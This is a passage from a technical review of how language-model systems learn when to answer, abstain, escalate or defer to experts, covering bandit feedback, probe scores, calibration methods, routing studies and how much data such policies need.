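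Simulated users also tend to be more patient than real ones. If clarifying leads to a correct answer 90% of the time when everyone replies, its average loss is 0.10 from wrong answers plus 0.10 for asking, or 0.20. If a fifth of users leave without replying, and each counts as an unanswered question with a loss of 0.30, the average rises to 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.24.

Escalating to a stronger model is easy to label, because the developer can run that model on every question. For escalation to a person, Mao and colleagues write the cost as α × (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + β, where α weights the error and β is a fixed amount added for each escalation. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, an expert who is wrong 5% of the time has an average cost of 0.30. A developer who knows only the overall error rate can enter 0.30 for every training example, but the policy then can't learn which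 questions the expert handles well. Mozannar and Sontag's method avoids this by using the expert's decision on each training example, which takes a lot of the expert's time.

Two recent methods need fewer expert decisions. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) trains a model on a few of an expert's past decisions, predicts whether that expert would be right on each remaining image, and uses the predictions as labels. Any errors in those predictions carry over to the deferral rule. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction instead of training a deferral rule. Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single guess with a set of plausible labels, and the method sends ambiguous cases to the expert who seems most suitable based on a small set of assessments. The paper reports that this matched or beat learned rules when data were scarce,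 with up to 91.3% fewer expert annotations. In this form, the method suits tasks with a fixed list of labels and is harder to apply to open-ended questions.

### Learning from logs that record one action

A deployed system takes one action per question, so its log fills only one entry in each row of the matrix. Researchers call this bandit feedback. Such data can mislead a learner because the old policy chose which action to take on each question. For example, a system that escalates only its hardest questions might record 60% success for the stronger model and 80% for direct answers, even if the stronger model would do better on every question.

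The standard remedy for missing results from untried actions is to choose some actions at random and log the probability of each choice. If the system escalated a certain kind of question with probability 0.2, each escalated record gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 in training, to stand in for itself and four similar questions that the system didn't escalate. Small probabilities produce very large weights, which make the estimates noisy. If the system never escalated that kind of question, no weighting can recover the missing results.

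Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, train a policy that picks one of several language models for each prompt and learns only from the result of the model it picked. The reward is

r = w_q × q − w_c × min(c/τ, 1),

where q is the quality of the answer from 0 to 1, c is its price, τ is a cap on the price, and the weights w_q and w_c add up to 1. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a correct answer at half the capped price earns 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. If the average reward in that batch of training examples is 0.40, the update makes the policy more likely to pick that model for similar prompts. A further term in the training loss rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several models, so that it keeps trying alternatives. The two weights are also inputs to the policy, so an operator can change the balance between quality and price without retraining.

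Wei and colleagues trained this policy on five tasks and tested it on three others: programming, sentence completion and factual questions that require combining several documents. It averaged 66.1%, compared with 64.5% for always using the largest model and 52.5% for GraphRouter, a policy that learns from every model's result on each prompt. The lead over the largest model came entirely from the factual questions, a type of task the policy had already trained on using another dataset. On programming and sentence completion, it scored slightly below the largest model. The saving is more convincing because the policy cost about a seventh as much as the largest model on average across all eight tasks.

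The experiment simulated bandit feedback by hiding some of the results in a complete dataset. Training passed over the data 100 times and drew a new choice of model for each prompt on every pass, so the policy could learn from several models' results for the same prompt, whereas a real log normally holds only one result per prompt.

Some policies keep learning after deployment. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, 2026) allows the pool of experts to change over time and bounds the regret, which is the total excess loss compared with the best rule. The bound generally grows as T^(2/3) over T decisions, so the bound on average excess loss per decision shrinks as T^(−1/3). Reducing that average bound to a tenth takes a thousand times as many decisions, or a hundred times as many in low-noise conditions, where the total bound grows as √T. To test such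 a policy, a developer has to freeze one version of it.

### Out-of-fold probe scores

A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations can usually fit any labelling of 2,000 questions, even a random one, so its scores on the questions it was trained on will separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. A policy fitted to these scores puts nearly all its weight on the probe. The probe does much worse on new questions, and the policy gives sampling consistency too little weight to correct the probe's errors.

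Out-of-fold scoring keeps the policy from learning from scores on questions the probe was trained on. With 2,000 questions and five folds, the developer trains five probes on 1,600 questions each, and each probe scores the 400 it didn't train on. The policy learns from those 2,000 scores. The developer then trains a final probe on all 2,000 questions for use on new inputs. Because this probe had more training data, it will usually be slightly better than the other five, so the policy may rely on it a little less than it should. Near-duplicate questions have to go into the same fold, or a probe will score questions that it has effectively trained on.

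Random folds measure how the probe performs on new questions from familiar families. If the policy will face new families, each fold should be a whole family, so that the policy learns how reliable the probe is on families outside its training data. With only four or five families, one unusual family can distort the result.

A probe also needs wrong answers in its training data, and strong models produce fewer of them on existing datasets. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) reports that leading models' accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of the exam's release. If a model gets almost every training question right, the probe can't learn what the model's activations look like when the model is wrong.

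Hager and colleagues address this by training the probe on a damaged copy of the model. They damage the copy either by randomly switching off parts of its attention layers (dropout) or by training it to do worse on science questions that are easy for the original (unlearning). They then use the probe on the original model. They have no hard questions for tuning, so they choose the amount of damage that makes the probe's predictions vary most.

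These probes gave better-calibrated scores on hard questions than a probe trained on the undamaged model, with little loss on easy ones. The tests used multiple-choice science questions and three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well the method works for open-ended answers or larger models. When hard questions with known answers are available, adding them to the training data is simpler.

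### Scaling the signals and fitting the model

The signals have different scales, since a log probability can be −40 while an agreement share lies between 0 and 1. The developer usually subtracts each signal's average and divides by its standard deviation, both computed on the training data. Scaling each family separately can remove differences between families, but the developer then needs a sample of questions from any new family before running the policy on it.

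Some signals will be missing, such as activations from a closed model or retrieval agreement before a search. If the developer enters zero for a missing agreement score, the policy treats it as evidence that the passages contradict the answer. A better choice is to enter the score's training average and add a second input that is 1 when the score is missing and 0 otherwise. This second input can cause problems if a signal is missing only in certain families, because the policy can use it to identify the family. Removing signals at random during training weakens the link between missing signals and families.

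The model that maps signals to losses can be simple. Logistic regression adds up the weighted signals and converts the sum into a probability. Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that remain after the previous ones. They can learn how signals interact, for example that agreement between samples is a reliable sign of a correct answer on recall questions but an unreliable one when the wording is ambiguous. Logistic regression can learn this only if the developer adds a combined signal. A small neural network can also learn such interactions but usually needs more tuning.

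Jiang and colleagues use boosted trees of depth three or four and a calibrated logistic regression, with these settings fixed in advance for all benchmarks. They also include simpler candidates that always take the same action or assign one action to each cluster of inputs, and they use nested cross-validation to choose among all the candidates.

The model can predict the loss from each action directly, or it can predict the chance that each action leads to a correct result, and the developer adds the costs later. With the second approach, if the price of a search doubles, the developer can change one number without refitting the model.

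### Pooling

The simplest way to learn from several families is to pool them, which means fitting one policy to all their questions together. This works well if a signal means the same thing in every family. Suppose instead that, when 70% of sampled answers agree, the model is right 90% of the time in family A and 55% of the time in family B. A policy fitted to equal numbers of these questions estimates

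(0.90 + 0.55) / 2 = 72.5%.

With the penalties used so far, the threshold for answering is 70%, so the policy answers questions in both families. In family B it loses 0.45 per question, although abstaining would lose only 0.30.

The pooled policy is still the best choice given its inputs. Across both families, answering loses 0.275 on average, while abstaining loses 0.30. Answering in A and abstaining in B would reduce the average loss to 0.20, but the policy would need an input that distinguishes the two families.

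*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) shows that the same cancellation happens with real data. The paper measures expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For one model, overconfidence in some subjects offset underconfidence in others, so the ECE was only 0.02 over five subjects combined but 250% higher on virology alone.

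### Training in episodes

Episodic training prepares the policy for new families by treating known ones as new. In each round, the developer sets one family aside, fits the policy to the others, and measures its loss on the family set aside. The developer then adjusts the training procedure to reduce that loss. A simple version uses the average loss over all rounds to decide which signals to include and how strongly to limit their weights. A more elaborate version adjusts a neural network after every round. The families reserved for the final test can't be used in any round.

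In the example with families A and B, episodic training would show that 70% agreement means something different in each family. The policy could then learn to give agreement less weight and use more consistent signals. If there are no such signals, episodic training can't separate A from B either.

The number of families limits how many different episodes a developer can create. Li and colleagues create more by mixing subjects, for example 80% biology and 20% history. They build 20,000 training mixtures from the 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each mixture comes with 20 unlabelled questions and a curve showing how accurate the model's answers are above each confidence level. Their network learns to predict the curve from the 20 questions. The mixtures cover many combinations of subjects, but they all consist of multiple-choice exam questions.

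### Predicting calibration from unlabelled questions

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by one number, the temperature τ, before turning them into probabilities. If the model is choosing between two options whose logits differ by 2, the favoured option has a probability of 0.88 at τ = 1 and 0.73 at τ = 2. If we treat the agreement share of 0.70 in the earlier example as a two-way probability, correcting it to 0.90 in family A requires τ = 0.39 and correcting it to 0.55 in family B requires τ = 4.2, so no single temperature works for both families.

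A developer who knows nothing about the next family can fit the temperature on families that the model didn't train on, so that it reflects the model's overconfidence on unfamiliar tasks. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) does this for models that make decisions, with a separate temperature for each type of question. It doesn't allow temperatures below 1, so calibration can lower confidence but not raise it. Temperature scaling added 6.7 points to the benchmark score of the untuned Gemma 4 31B and 10.0 points to that of Gemma 4 12B. In the example, the same limit would allow the correction for family B but leave the policy too cautious in family A.

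*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) predicts a temperature for each task from the task's questions alone. A small network takes the language model's internal features for one question and outputs a temperature. The average over all available questions is the task's temperature. To train the network, Shen and colleagues repeatedly choose a random task, average the network's temperatures over a batch of the task's questions, and adjust the network so that the correct answers get higher probabilities.

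They tested the method on LLaMA-2-Chat 7B by training on 56 MMLU subjects and applying the result to the remaining one, for each of the 57 subjects in turn:

| Method | What it uses from the new subject | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | Nothing | 0.260 |
| One temperature from the other subjects | Nothing | 0.119 |
| Thermometer | Unlabelled questions | 0.078 |
| Temperature fitted to the new subject | Questions and correct answers | 0.062 |

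Thermometer also beat a temperature fitted to labelled questions when there were fewer than about 30 labels. Its results improved sharply when the number of training subjects rose from five to ten, and more slowly after that.

However, a new exam subject is a much smaller change than a new family of tasks. BIG-bench has more varied tasks, and on 23 of its datasets, Thermometer did about as well with LLaMA-2-Chat as a single temperature taken from the other datasets. With FLAN-T5-XL, it did better than the single temperature on 20 of the 23. On six question-answering datasets with free-form answers, its average ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.071 for the single temperature and 0.029 for temperatures fitted with labels. These results suggest that unlabelled questions help most when the training tasks closely resemble the new one.

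A later method uses the pre-trained model, the version that exists before developers train it to follow instructions, as a reference for confidence. That further training often makes a model overconfident, while the pre-trained version is usually better calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) runs both versions on unlabelled questions and chooses the temperature that brings their confidence closest together. It uses only questions on which the two versions give the same answer, because otherwise the pre-trained model's confidence refers to a different answer, and matching it can push the temperature up without limit.

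On MMLU, this reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B from 23.68% to 8.60%, compared with 9.75% for temperature scaling with labels. Luo and colleagues also used pre-trained Gemma-3-12B to calibrate another company's model, GPT-4o, and reduced its ECE on medical questions from 21.23% to 6.99%. The method depends on the pre-trained model being well calibrated on the new task, and checking that requires labels.

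Li and colleagues use their predicted curves to choose the confidence level above which a model should answer. With a target of at least 90% correct among PaLM2-Large's answers on a mixture of MMLU subjects, their method met the target on 85% of mixtures. A single threshold from the pooled data met it on 64%, and a threshold from the average of the subjects' separate curves met it on 78%. A threshold from the same 20 questions with their correct answers met it on only 47%, because so few examples give a very rough curve. Part of the method's gain comes from more cautious thresholds, since the training penalises overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates. These thresholds kept 80% of the correct answers, compared with 88% for the pooled threshold.

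Calibration may also depend more on the language model than on the task. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies stated confidence in 14 combinations of model and task. Using one temperature for all 14 gave an average ECE of 0.157. Fitting a separate temperature for each task lowered it only to 0.155, while fitting one for each combination lowered it to 0.072. A developer who changes the language model will therefore probably need to recalibrate the policy, even if the tasks stay the same.

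### Adapting from a few labelled examples

Labels from the new family give more direct evidence. Suppose the developer of the pooled policy marks twenty questions from family B on which 70% of the samples agree, and the model is right on 11. The developer doesn't want to discard the pooled estimate of 72.5% on the basis of twenty questions, so it counts as ten earlier questions with 7.25 correct answers. The new estimate is

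(7.25 + 11) / (10 + 20) = 18.25 / 30 = 61%.

This is below the threshold of 70%, so the policy now abstains and loses 0.30 per question instead of 0.45.

An estimate from twenty labels can still be wrong by chance. If 14 or more of the answers had been right, the estimate would have stayed above 70% and the policy would have kept answering. With a true accuracy of 55%, about 13% of samples contain that many right answers. The twenty labels also apply only to questions with 70% agreement, and covering ten levels of agreement this way would take 200. Fitting a temperature or a two-parameter correction to labelled questions from every level takes fewer labels.

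This result is evidence of few-shot adaptation, but it doesn't show that the policy transfers to new families without labels, because the policy answered wrongly in B until the developer marked some of B's answers. A policy that transfers without labels would have to abstain on those questions from the start. Thermometer doesn't need labels for a new task, but it does need the task's questions. The term "few-shot" doesn't always mean that labels were used, since Li and colleagues use it for 20 unlabelled questions.

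*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues that developers should recalibrate on a small labelled set for every new dataset, as a normal part of adapting a model. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* shows that this can work but doesn't always. Thresholds chosen on ARC, a set of school science questions, were meant to keep errors below 20%, but on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, every model exceeded that limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Recalibrating on TruthfulQA reduced the excess for Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points to 0.9. For Llama3.1-8B it stayed near 30, because that model's stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

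### Adapting to a new expert

Escalation raises a similar problem, because a policy trained with one doctor may make poor decisions when another takes over. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) trains a deferral rule, or rejector, that adapts to an expert who was not in its training data. The rule receives a context set, a small sample of that expert's past decisions together with the correct answers. A new doctor could provide one by diagnosing some old cases before starting work.

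An encoder turns each example in the context set into a list of numbers and averages these lists into a profile of the expert. The rejector combines this profile with the features of the current case. It is trained on many experts, each with their own context set, and learns how a profile relates to the cases that expert gets right. It can then adapt to a new expert without further training. A more refined version gives more weight to examples that resemble the current case, so it can defer to an expert who is poor overall but good at similar cases.

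Tailor and colleagues compared the profile method with a rule trained for the average expert, and with the same rule after a few training updates on the new expert's examples. The tests covered ordinary photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, with context sets of 50 examples for the first two and 140 for the third. The profile method gave the most accurate decisions when the experts had very different strengths. Its advantage shrank as the experts became more alike, since a rule for the average expert then suits all of them. Tailor and colleagues also tried model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which simulates the later updates during training, but had trouble keeping both the classifier and the rejector accurate.

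When an expert had no context set, the system made nearly 99% of the decisions itself. This is reasonable if nothing is known about the expert, but it could be dangerous if the classifier is also weak on those cases. All the experts in these tests were simulated, with perfect accuracy on a few chosen classes and a fixed chance of being right on the rest. The results show that a policy can adapt to new experts on a familiar task, but not whether it can adapt to a new task.

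*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* points out that such rejectors tie an expert's record to particular class labels and can learn shortcuts, such as deferring whenever the picture shows a certain class because the training experts were good at it. The shortcut fails when a new expert has other strengths. The paper's method estimates an expert's skill on each class but hides the class names from the rejector, which receives the classifier's confidence in its top choice and the expert's estimated skill on that class. In tests that included real human annotators, this method improved decisions for new experts and used fewer annotations than the alternatives.

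A policy for language models can take a similar precaution by using an estimate of the stronger model's success on similar questions as an input instead of the dataset's name. Given the name, the policy can learn to escalate every question from a dataset on which the stronger model did well, and that rule is useless for a new dataset. The estimate provides the relevant information and is also available for new datasets.

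## How much data a learned policy needs

A policy with forty signals and boosted trees can fit almost any pattern in its training questions, including patterns that arose by chance. With only a few hundred questions, a cruder policy may do better. Jiang and colleagues offer a theory of when this happens, built on four classes of policy:

1. A fixed action is the same for every input.
2. A group policy sorts inputs into a few clusters by their signals and assigns one action to each cluster.
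3. A per-input policy calculates an action from each input's own signals, as logistic regression and boosted trees do.
4. A gated policy first consults an outside source, such as text that software has read off an image. If the source is clear enough, a simple rule picks the action. Otherwise a policy from one of the other classes decides.

Each class can reproduce any policy from the classes above it in the list. For example, a group policy that assigns the same action to every cluster is a fixed action.

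### Why the most flexible class can lose

The most flexible class of policies contains the best policies of the other classes, so with unlimited data it is at least as good as they are. But a developer with limited data has to pick a policy by its results on a sample, and a larger class contains more policies that look good on the sample by luck.

Statisticians measure the flexibility of a class of two-action policies by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign the two actions in every possible combination. According to *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017), the best possible guarantees on a learned policy's excess loss over the best policy in its class scale as √(VC/n), where VC is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples. A linear rule has a VC dimension of 13 with 12 signals and 42 with 41, so the second needs about three times as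 many examples for the same guarantee. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018) proves a similar bound for more than two actions, using a different measure of flexibility.

Suppose the best group policy has a loss of 0.20 and the best per-input policy has a loss of 0.15. Suppose also that learning from n examples adds 1/√n to the first loss and 3/√n to the second. With 400 examples, the losses are 0.25 and 0.30, so the group policy is better. With 10,000, they are 0.21 and 0.18, so the per-input policy is better. The losses are equal at 1,600 examples.

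*Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (2016) handles this trade-off by subtracting a penalty for flexibility from each class's measured result and choosing the class with the best result after the penalty. Jiang and colleagues instead estimate three limits on what a policy can gain and use them to predict which class will perform best.

### Three limits on the gain

The simplest limit is how often another action would help. Let R be the set of inputs on which some other action has a lower loss than the best fixed action. No policy can gain more than

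P(R) × the largest saving on any input in R.

If another action helps on 1% of inputs and saves at most 1 each time, even a perfect policy gains only 0.01 per input.

The next limit concerns per-input policies. Jiang and colleagues analyse a policy that normally answers but abstains on the share q of inputs where its confidence is lowest. Let L_r be the average loss of a right answer, L_w that of a wrong answer and L_a that of abstaining. If the model would have answered a share w of those low-confidence inputs wrongly, abstaining on them changes the average loss by

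−q × (L_w − L_r) × (w − w_min), with w_min = (L_a − L_r)/(L_w − L_r).

Abstaining therefore reduces the loss only if w, the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong, is above w_min. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, the loss is 0.05 for a right answer, 1.55 for a wrong one and 1 for abstaining, so w_min is (1 − 0.05)/(1.55 − 0.05) = 0.633, or 63.3%.

A developer has to estimate w from a sample, and if w is close to w_min the sample may show a gain where there is really a loss. Jiang and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, to find how many examples make the sign trustworthy:

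n = 2a(1 − a) ln(2/d) / (q b²).

Here a is the AUROC of the confidence signal, which stands in for w, and b is the margin a − w_min. The share of inputs on which the policy abstains is q, d is the accepted probability of error, and ln is the natural logarithm. For FOLIO, a = 0.687, b = 0.053, q = 0.3 and d = 0.05, so

n = 2 × 0.687 × 0.313 × 3.689 / (0.3 × 0.053²) ≈ 1,883.

Using the unrounded margin, Jiang and colleagues calculate that 1,898 examples are required, but they had 203. Only the least confident 30%, about 61 examples, help estimate w. A share estimated from 61 examples has a standard error of about 0.06, which is larger than the margin, b, of 0.053. Because b is squared, halving it quadruples the number of examples required. The paper also proves that no other method of analysing the same data could improve on this dependence on b.

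The last limit is the gain available from groups. If group g holds a share p_g of the inputs, and its best action loses γ_g less on average than the best fixed action does there, the best group policy gains

Σ p_g γ_g.

On HallusionBench, a set of image questions designed to mislead models, the best fixed action was to abstain. When the inputs were split into four groups, abstaining was still best in three. In the fourth, which held 27.4% of the inputs, answering had a loss 0.170 lower than abstaining. The available gain over always abstaining was therefore 0.274 × 0.170 = 0.047, and the learned group policy gained 0.048. A group policy also needs enough examples in each group to identify the best action, and the number needed rises steeply as γ_g shrinks.

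### Results on five benchmarks

On HallusionBench, A-OKVQA (image questions that require outside knowledge) and FOLIO, the system could answer with the small vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, escalate to the 7-billion-parameter version, retrieve or abstain. To retrieve, the 3B model described the image or listed the key facts and then answered again, without searching or adding information from outside the model.

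The loss was the sum of 1 for a wrong result, a harm score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and 0.05 times an operating penalty (1 for answering, 2 for retrieving, 2.3 for escalating and 0 for abstaining). InternVL2.5-8B, a vision-language model from outside the Qwen series, scored harm on the image questions by checking each answer against the picture. On FOLIO, every wrong answer had a harm score of 0.5. Abstaining counted as wrong but harmless, so its loss was always 1.

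On SMS-Spam, the system chose between three simple text classifiers and abstaining, with no language model involved. The first classifier already labelled 99.1% of messages correctly. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, the system chose between a simple predictor and copying text that software had extracted from the image. The loss there was 1 minus the answer's score.

Jiang and colleagues used five-fold nested cross-validation and repeated it with five random seeds, which gave 25 outer folds per benchmark. The table shows the average loss of the best policy in each class:

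| Benchmark | Inputs | Fixed action | Groups | Per input | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS-Spam | 1,114 | **0.059** | 0.059 | 0.059 | – |
| HallusionBench | 920 | 1.000 | 0.909 | **0.897** | – |
| A-OKVQA | 1,145 | 0.414 | 0.390 | **0.381** | – |
| FOLIO | 203 | 0.752 | **0.720** | 0.755 | – |
| TextVQA | 5,000 | 0.846 | 0.845 | 0.860 | **0.821** |

On the first four benchmarks, the class of policy that the theory predicted performed best. Another action would have helped on only 0.9% of the spam messages, so the group policies all ended up always taking the fixed action, and the best per-input policy was 0.0002 worse. The formula requires 23 examples for HallusionBench and 45 for A-OKVQA, far fewer than were available, and per-input policies did best on both. On FOLIO, the best per-input policy in the main comparison did slightly worse than always answering, while a policy with six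 groups reduced the loss by 0.033. One of two learning-to-defer methods adapted as baselines also beat always answering on FOLIO, with a loss of 0.748, but did worse than the six-group policy.

Some of these results depend on how the groups are formed or how the loss is weighted. The group policies in the table come from k-means, which clusters inputs with similar signals. When Jiang and colleagues formed the groups with a shallow decision tree instead, the loss on A-OKVQA fell to 0.374, below that of the per-input policy, and the loss on FOLIO rose to 0.798, well above that of always answering. How a developer forms the groups can therefore matter more than the choice of policy class. On HallusionBench, modest changes to the weights in the loss gave the group policy the lowest loss in two of seven versions.

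The FOLIO result also depends on knowing in advance to use groups. When the policy class was chosen by cross-validation on the inner folds, the choice was groups in 19 of the 25 outer folds, a per-input policy in 4 and a fixed action in 2. The average loss was then about 0.749, which removed nearly all of the 0.033 gain. Jiang and colleagues argue that their formula would have prevented this by ruling out per-input policies. They also prove a bound on how much worse the class picked by cross-validation can be than the best class, but with three classes on FOLIO the bound is more than 1, which is too loose to be useful for a gain of 0.033.

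The gate's win on TextVQA is weak evidence about gates in general, because only the gated policy received the signals from the text-reading software. The other classes might have done as well with the same information. A test on A-OKVQA is more informative, because per-input policies received the same outside source as the gate, a set of explanations written by people, in several forms. A simple gate reached 0.355, against 0.374 for the best per-input policy. But the writers knew the correct answers, so no deployed system would have such a source. In simulations, the gate won whenever its source was informative enough, with 300 examples as well as with 4,800, because its advantage came from new information.

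### Weak points in the argument

The formula substitutes AUROC for w, but AUROC measures how well the signal ranks all inputs, while w is the share of errors among the least confident ones and depends on how many errors there are. On A-OKVQA the small model answers 83.1% of questions correctly, so even with a perfect signal, errors could make up only 0.169/0.3 = 56% of the least confident 30%. Abstaining lowers the loss only when that share exceeds 63%, so abstaining at q = 0.3 must raise it. The formula still gives a margin of 0.246 and requires just 45 examples, because the AUROC is 0.874. The per-input policy's win on A-OKVQA must come from abstaining less often or from using the other actions.

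The theorem covers only the choice between answering and abstaining, and Jiang and colleagues describe its use for richer policies as a proxy. It also measures gains against always answering, which even a policy that abstained at random would beat on HallusionBench, because answering there loses 1.085 on average and abstaining loses 1. The requirement of 23 examples doesn't establish that the signals are useful, and it rests on only the 7 least confident inputs. It also leaves out a smaller term in Bernstein's inequality that matters when n is low. Restoring that term raises the requirement to about 52 for HallusionBench and 2,200 for FOLIO.

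The formula can also overestimate how much data a developer needs. When Jiang and colleagues simulated the estimate of w with known margins, its sign was right 95% of the time at 43% to 69% of the calculated n. For FOLIO, that would mean roughly 800 to 1,300 examples, still several times the 203 available. The simulation drew right and wrong answers directly and didn't train a policy.

Another limitation is that Jiang and colleagues computed the diagnostics from the outer test folds, so they predicted the winners in hindsight. A developer could compute the same quantities on separate data, but small samples make them unreliable. With 203 examples, the usual formula gives FOLIO's AUROC a standard error of about 0.04. Shifting the margin by one standard error changes the required n from 1,900 to about 600 in one direction and to more than 20,000 in the other.

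All these calculations treat the examples as independent. *FOL2NS* (2026) notes that FOLIO's 1,001 training and 203 validation examples come from 487 stories. Many of them therefore share premises and carry less information than the same number of unrelated examples. Even a developer who used all 1,204 examples would have fewer than the 1,900 needed.

The group policy's better result on FOLIO isn't guaranteed either. The paper gives a sample size that is sufficient for a group's chosen action to do no worse than the fixed one. For FOLIO's most valuable group, that size is more than 600 examples in total, even if losses within the group didn't vary at all. So the theory explains why the per-input policy was unreliable with 203 examples, but it can't guarantee the group policy's result at that size.

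Jiang and colleagues report each loss with a standard deviation across five seeds, and describe the group policy's lead over the fixed action on FOLIO as 4.5 standard deviations. The seeds change the folds and the fitting but not the 203 questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, warns against using seed variation to compare models because it leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of test items. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data sampling, initialisation and the choice of settings all have a marked effect on results. If the group policy abstained on a fifth of the FOLIO questions and answered the rest, a gain of 0.033 would have a standard error of about 0.021 from the choice of questions alone, compared with a seed deviation of 0.007. The lead would then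 be only about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

### When more data stops helping

Routers choose among language models, a decision much like escalation, and studies of them use far more data. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best averaged 77.01% accuracy, and a k-means group policy averaged 76.78%. Always picking a model that answers correctly, where one exists, would have scored 10 to 30 points higher than the best router on each benchmark.

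To test whether more data would close this gap, Lu and colleagues expanded one training set from 23,027 to 302,371 questions. Across eight routers, accuracy rose by 0.47 points on average. Adding a larger text encoder and training it along with the router brought the total gain to 1.24 points, but the routers remained 13.27 points below the ideal choice. A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies what worked on similar past questions, matched their average without any such training. The routers had mostly learned which models are good overall. They saw only the text of the question, and Lu and colleagues suggest giving them evidence from a first attempt at an answer. Sampling consistency and answer probabilities provide this kind of evidence.

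Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, also found that simple routers perform well. Linear regression averaged 53.14 and a nearest-neighbour rule 52.68, compared with 51.71 for a small neural network and 51.82 for a graph network (higher is better). Li argues that nearest-neighbour rules need less data, but in the proof, the amount of data required depends on how many independent ways the questions can vary. Halving the distance at which two questions count as similar multiplies that amount by 4 if there are 2 such ways and by about 268 million if there are 28. Li's estimates for the benchmark questions range from 2 to 28, so the proof supports the nearest-neighbour rule only near the lower end.

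A learned policy can perform nearly as well with much less training data. *FlexRouter* (2026) describes a router that selects sets of models. When trained on a quarter of the questions, it scored within 2.4 percentage points of its result with all of them. Each remaining question had a result for every model, so the finding doesn't apply to logs that record one action per question. Learned deferral to people was more sensitive to the amount of training data. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* reports that its accuracy on photographs fell substantially as the number of images labelled by experts shrank from 50,000 towards 2,000.

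### What the theory implies for a new task family

Every test of the regime theory trains and evaluates the policy on the same benchmark. The formula also assumes that future inputs come from the same population as the sample, so a large n is a reason to trust the policy only on questions from that population.

With the penalties from the earlier examples, abstaining lowers the average penalty when more than 30% of the withheld answers would have been wrong. In family A, the model gets 40% of its least confident answers wrong, and the policy abstains on the least confident 30% of questions. This lowers the average penalty by 0.3 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.03 per question, and substituting 0.40 for a in the formula gives a requirement of about 590 examples to confirm the gain. In family B, the model gets only 20% of its least confident answers wrong, so the same policy raises the average penalty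 by 0.03 per question. Even a million more examples from A wouldn't reveal this, so a developer measuring the evidence about unseen families has to count families rather than questions.

The theory also doesn't imply that a cruder policy will transfer better. A fixed action chosen on A may be wrong for B, and groups formed on A may mix questions from B that need different actions. Li trained routers on one dataset and tested them on others. Scores fell by 2.63 points for the nearest-neighbour rule, 3.33 for linear regression, and 6.67 for a version of the linear router that learns a profile of each model. Linear regression had scored higher than the nearest-neighbour rule on familiar data, so it still ended at 73.70, close to the latter's 73.91. The two linear routers differed by less than half a point on familiar data but by nearly four points on new data.

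A developer who has some labels from the new family can still use the formula to estimate how many are needed to check a policy there. Only the questions on which the policy would abstain need labels. In family B, where the true error share is 20% and the threshold is 30%, about 120 such labels would be enough to detect that abstaining on these questions is worse than answering them.

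## Experiments on the signals, within and across tasks

A policy can be no better than the signals it receives, however many questions it is trained on. Most experiments measure a signal's AUROC on new questions from the same dataset as the training questions. Signals usually do much worse on a different kind of task, and the drop is largest for probes.

### Probes, token probabilities and stated confidence

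Stated confidence is often a weak signal of whether an answer is correct. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) put 1,000 TriviaQA questions to Gemma 3 4B and asked for a confidence percentage with each answer. The model stated close to maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions but got only 57.2% of them right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance. The entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, had an AUROC of 0.701.

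A linear probe trained on 2,000 other TriviaQA questions reached 0.805 using the last layer. Across six combinations of layer and token position, the probes ranged from 0.619 to 0.837. The 0.837 is probably slightly inflated, because it is the best of six results on the test questions.

The signals rank in a similar order for vision-language models. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) tested ways to catch errors when a model misreads text in an image or video, such as a speed limit on a road sign. They measured abstention accuracy, the share of questions on which the system correctly chose to answer or abstain. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average abstention accuracy over four datasets was 0.604 for stated confidence, 0.646 for agreement among five samples and 0.669 for token probability. The best probe design, which trained a separate probe on each layer and combined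 the votes of probes from the five best layers, improved on the best existing method by 7.6% over both models in the study.

However, access to activations doesn't guarantee a better signal. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 error detectors on 17 datasets, including code, summaries and tool use. The highest scores came from detectors with access to the model's internals, but these detectors didn't consistently outperform the others. Stated confidence varied strongly across models and kinds of task.

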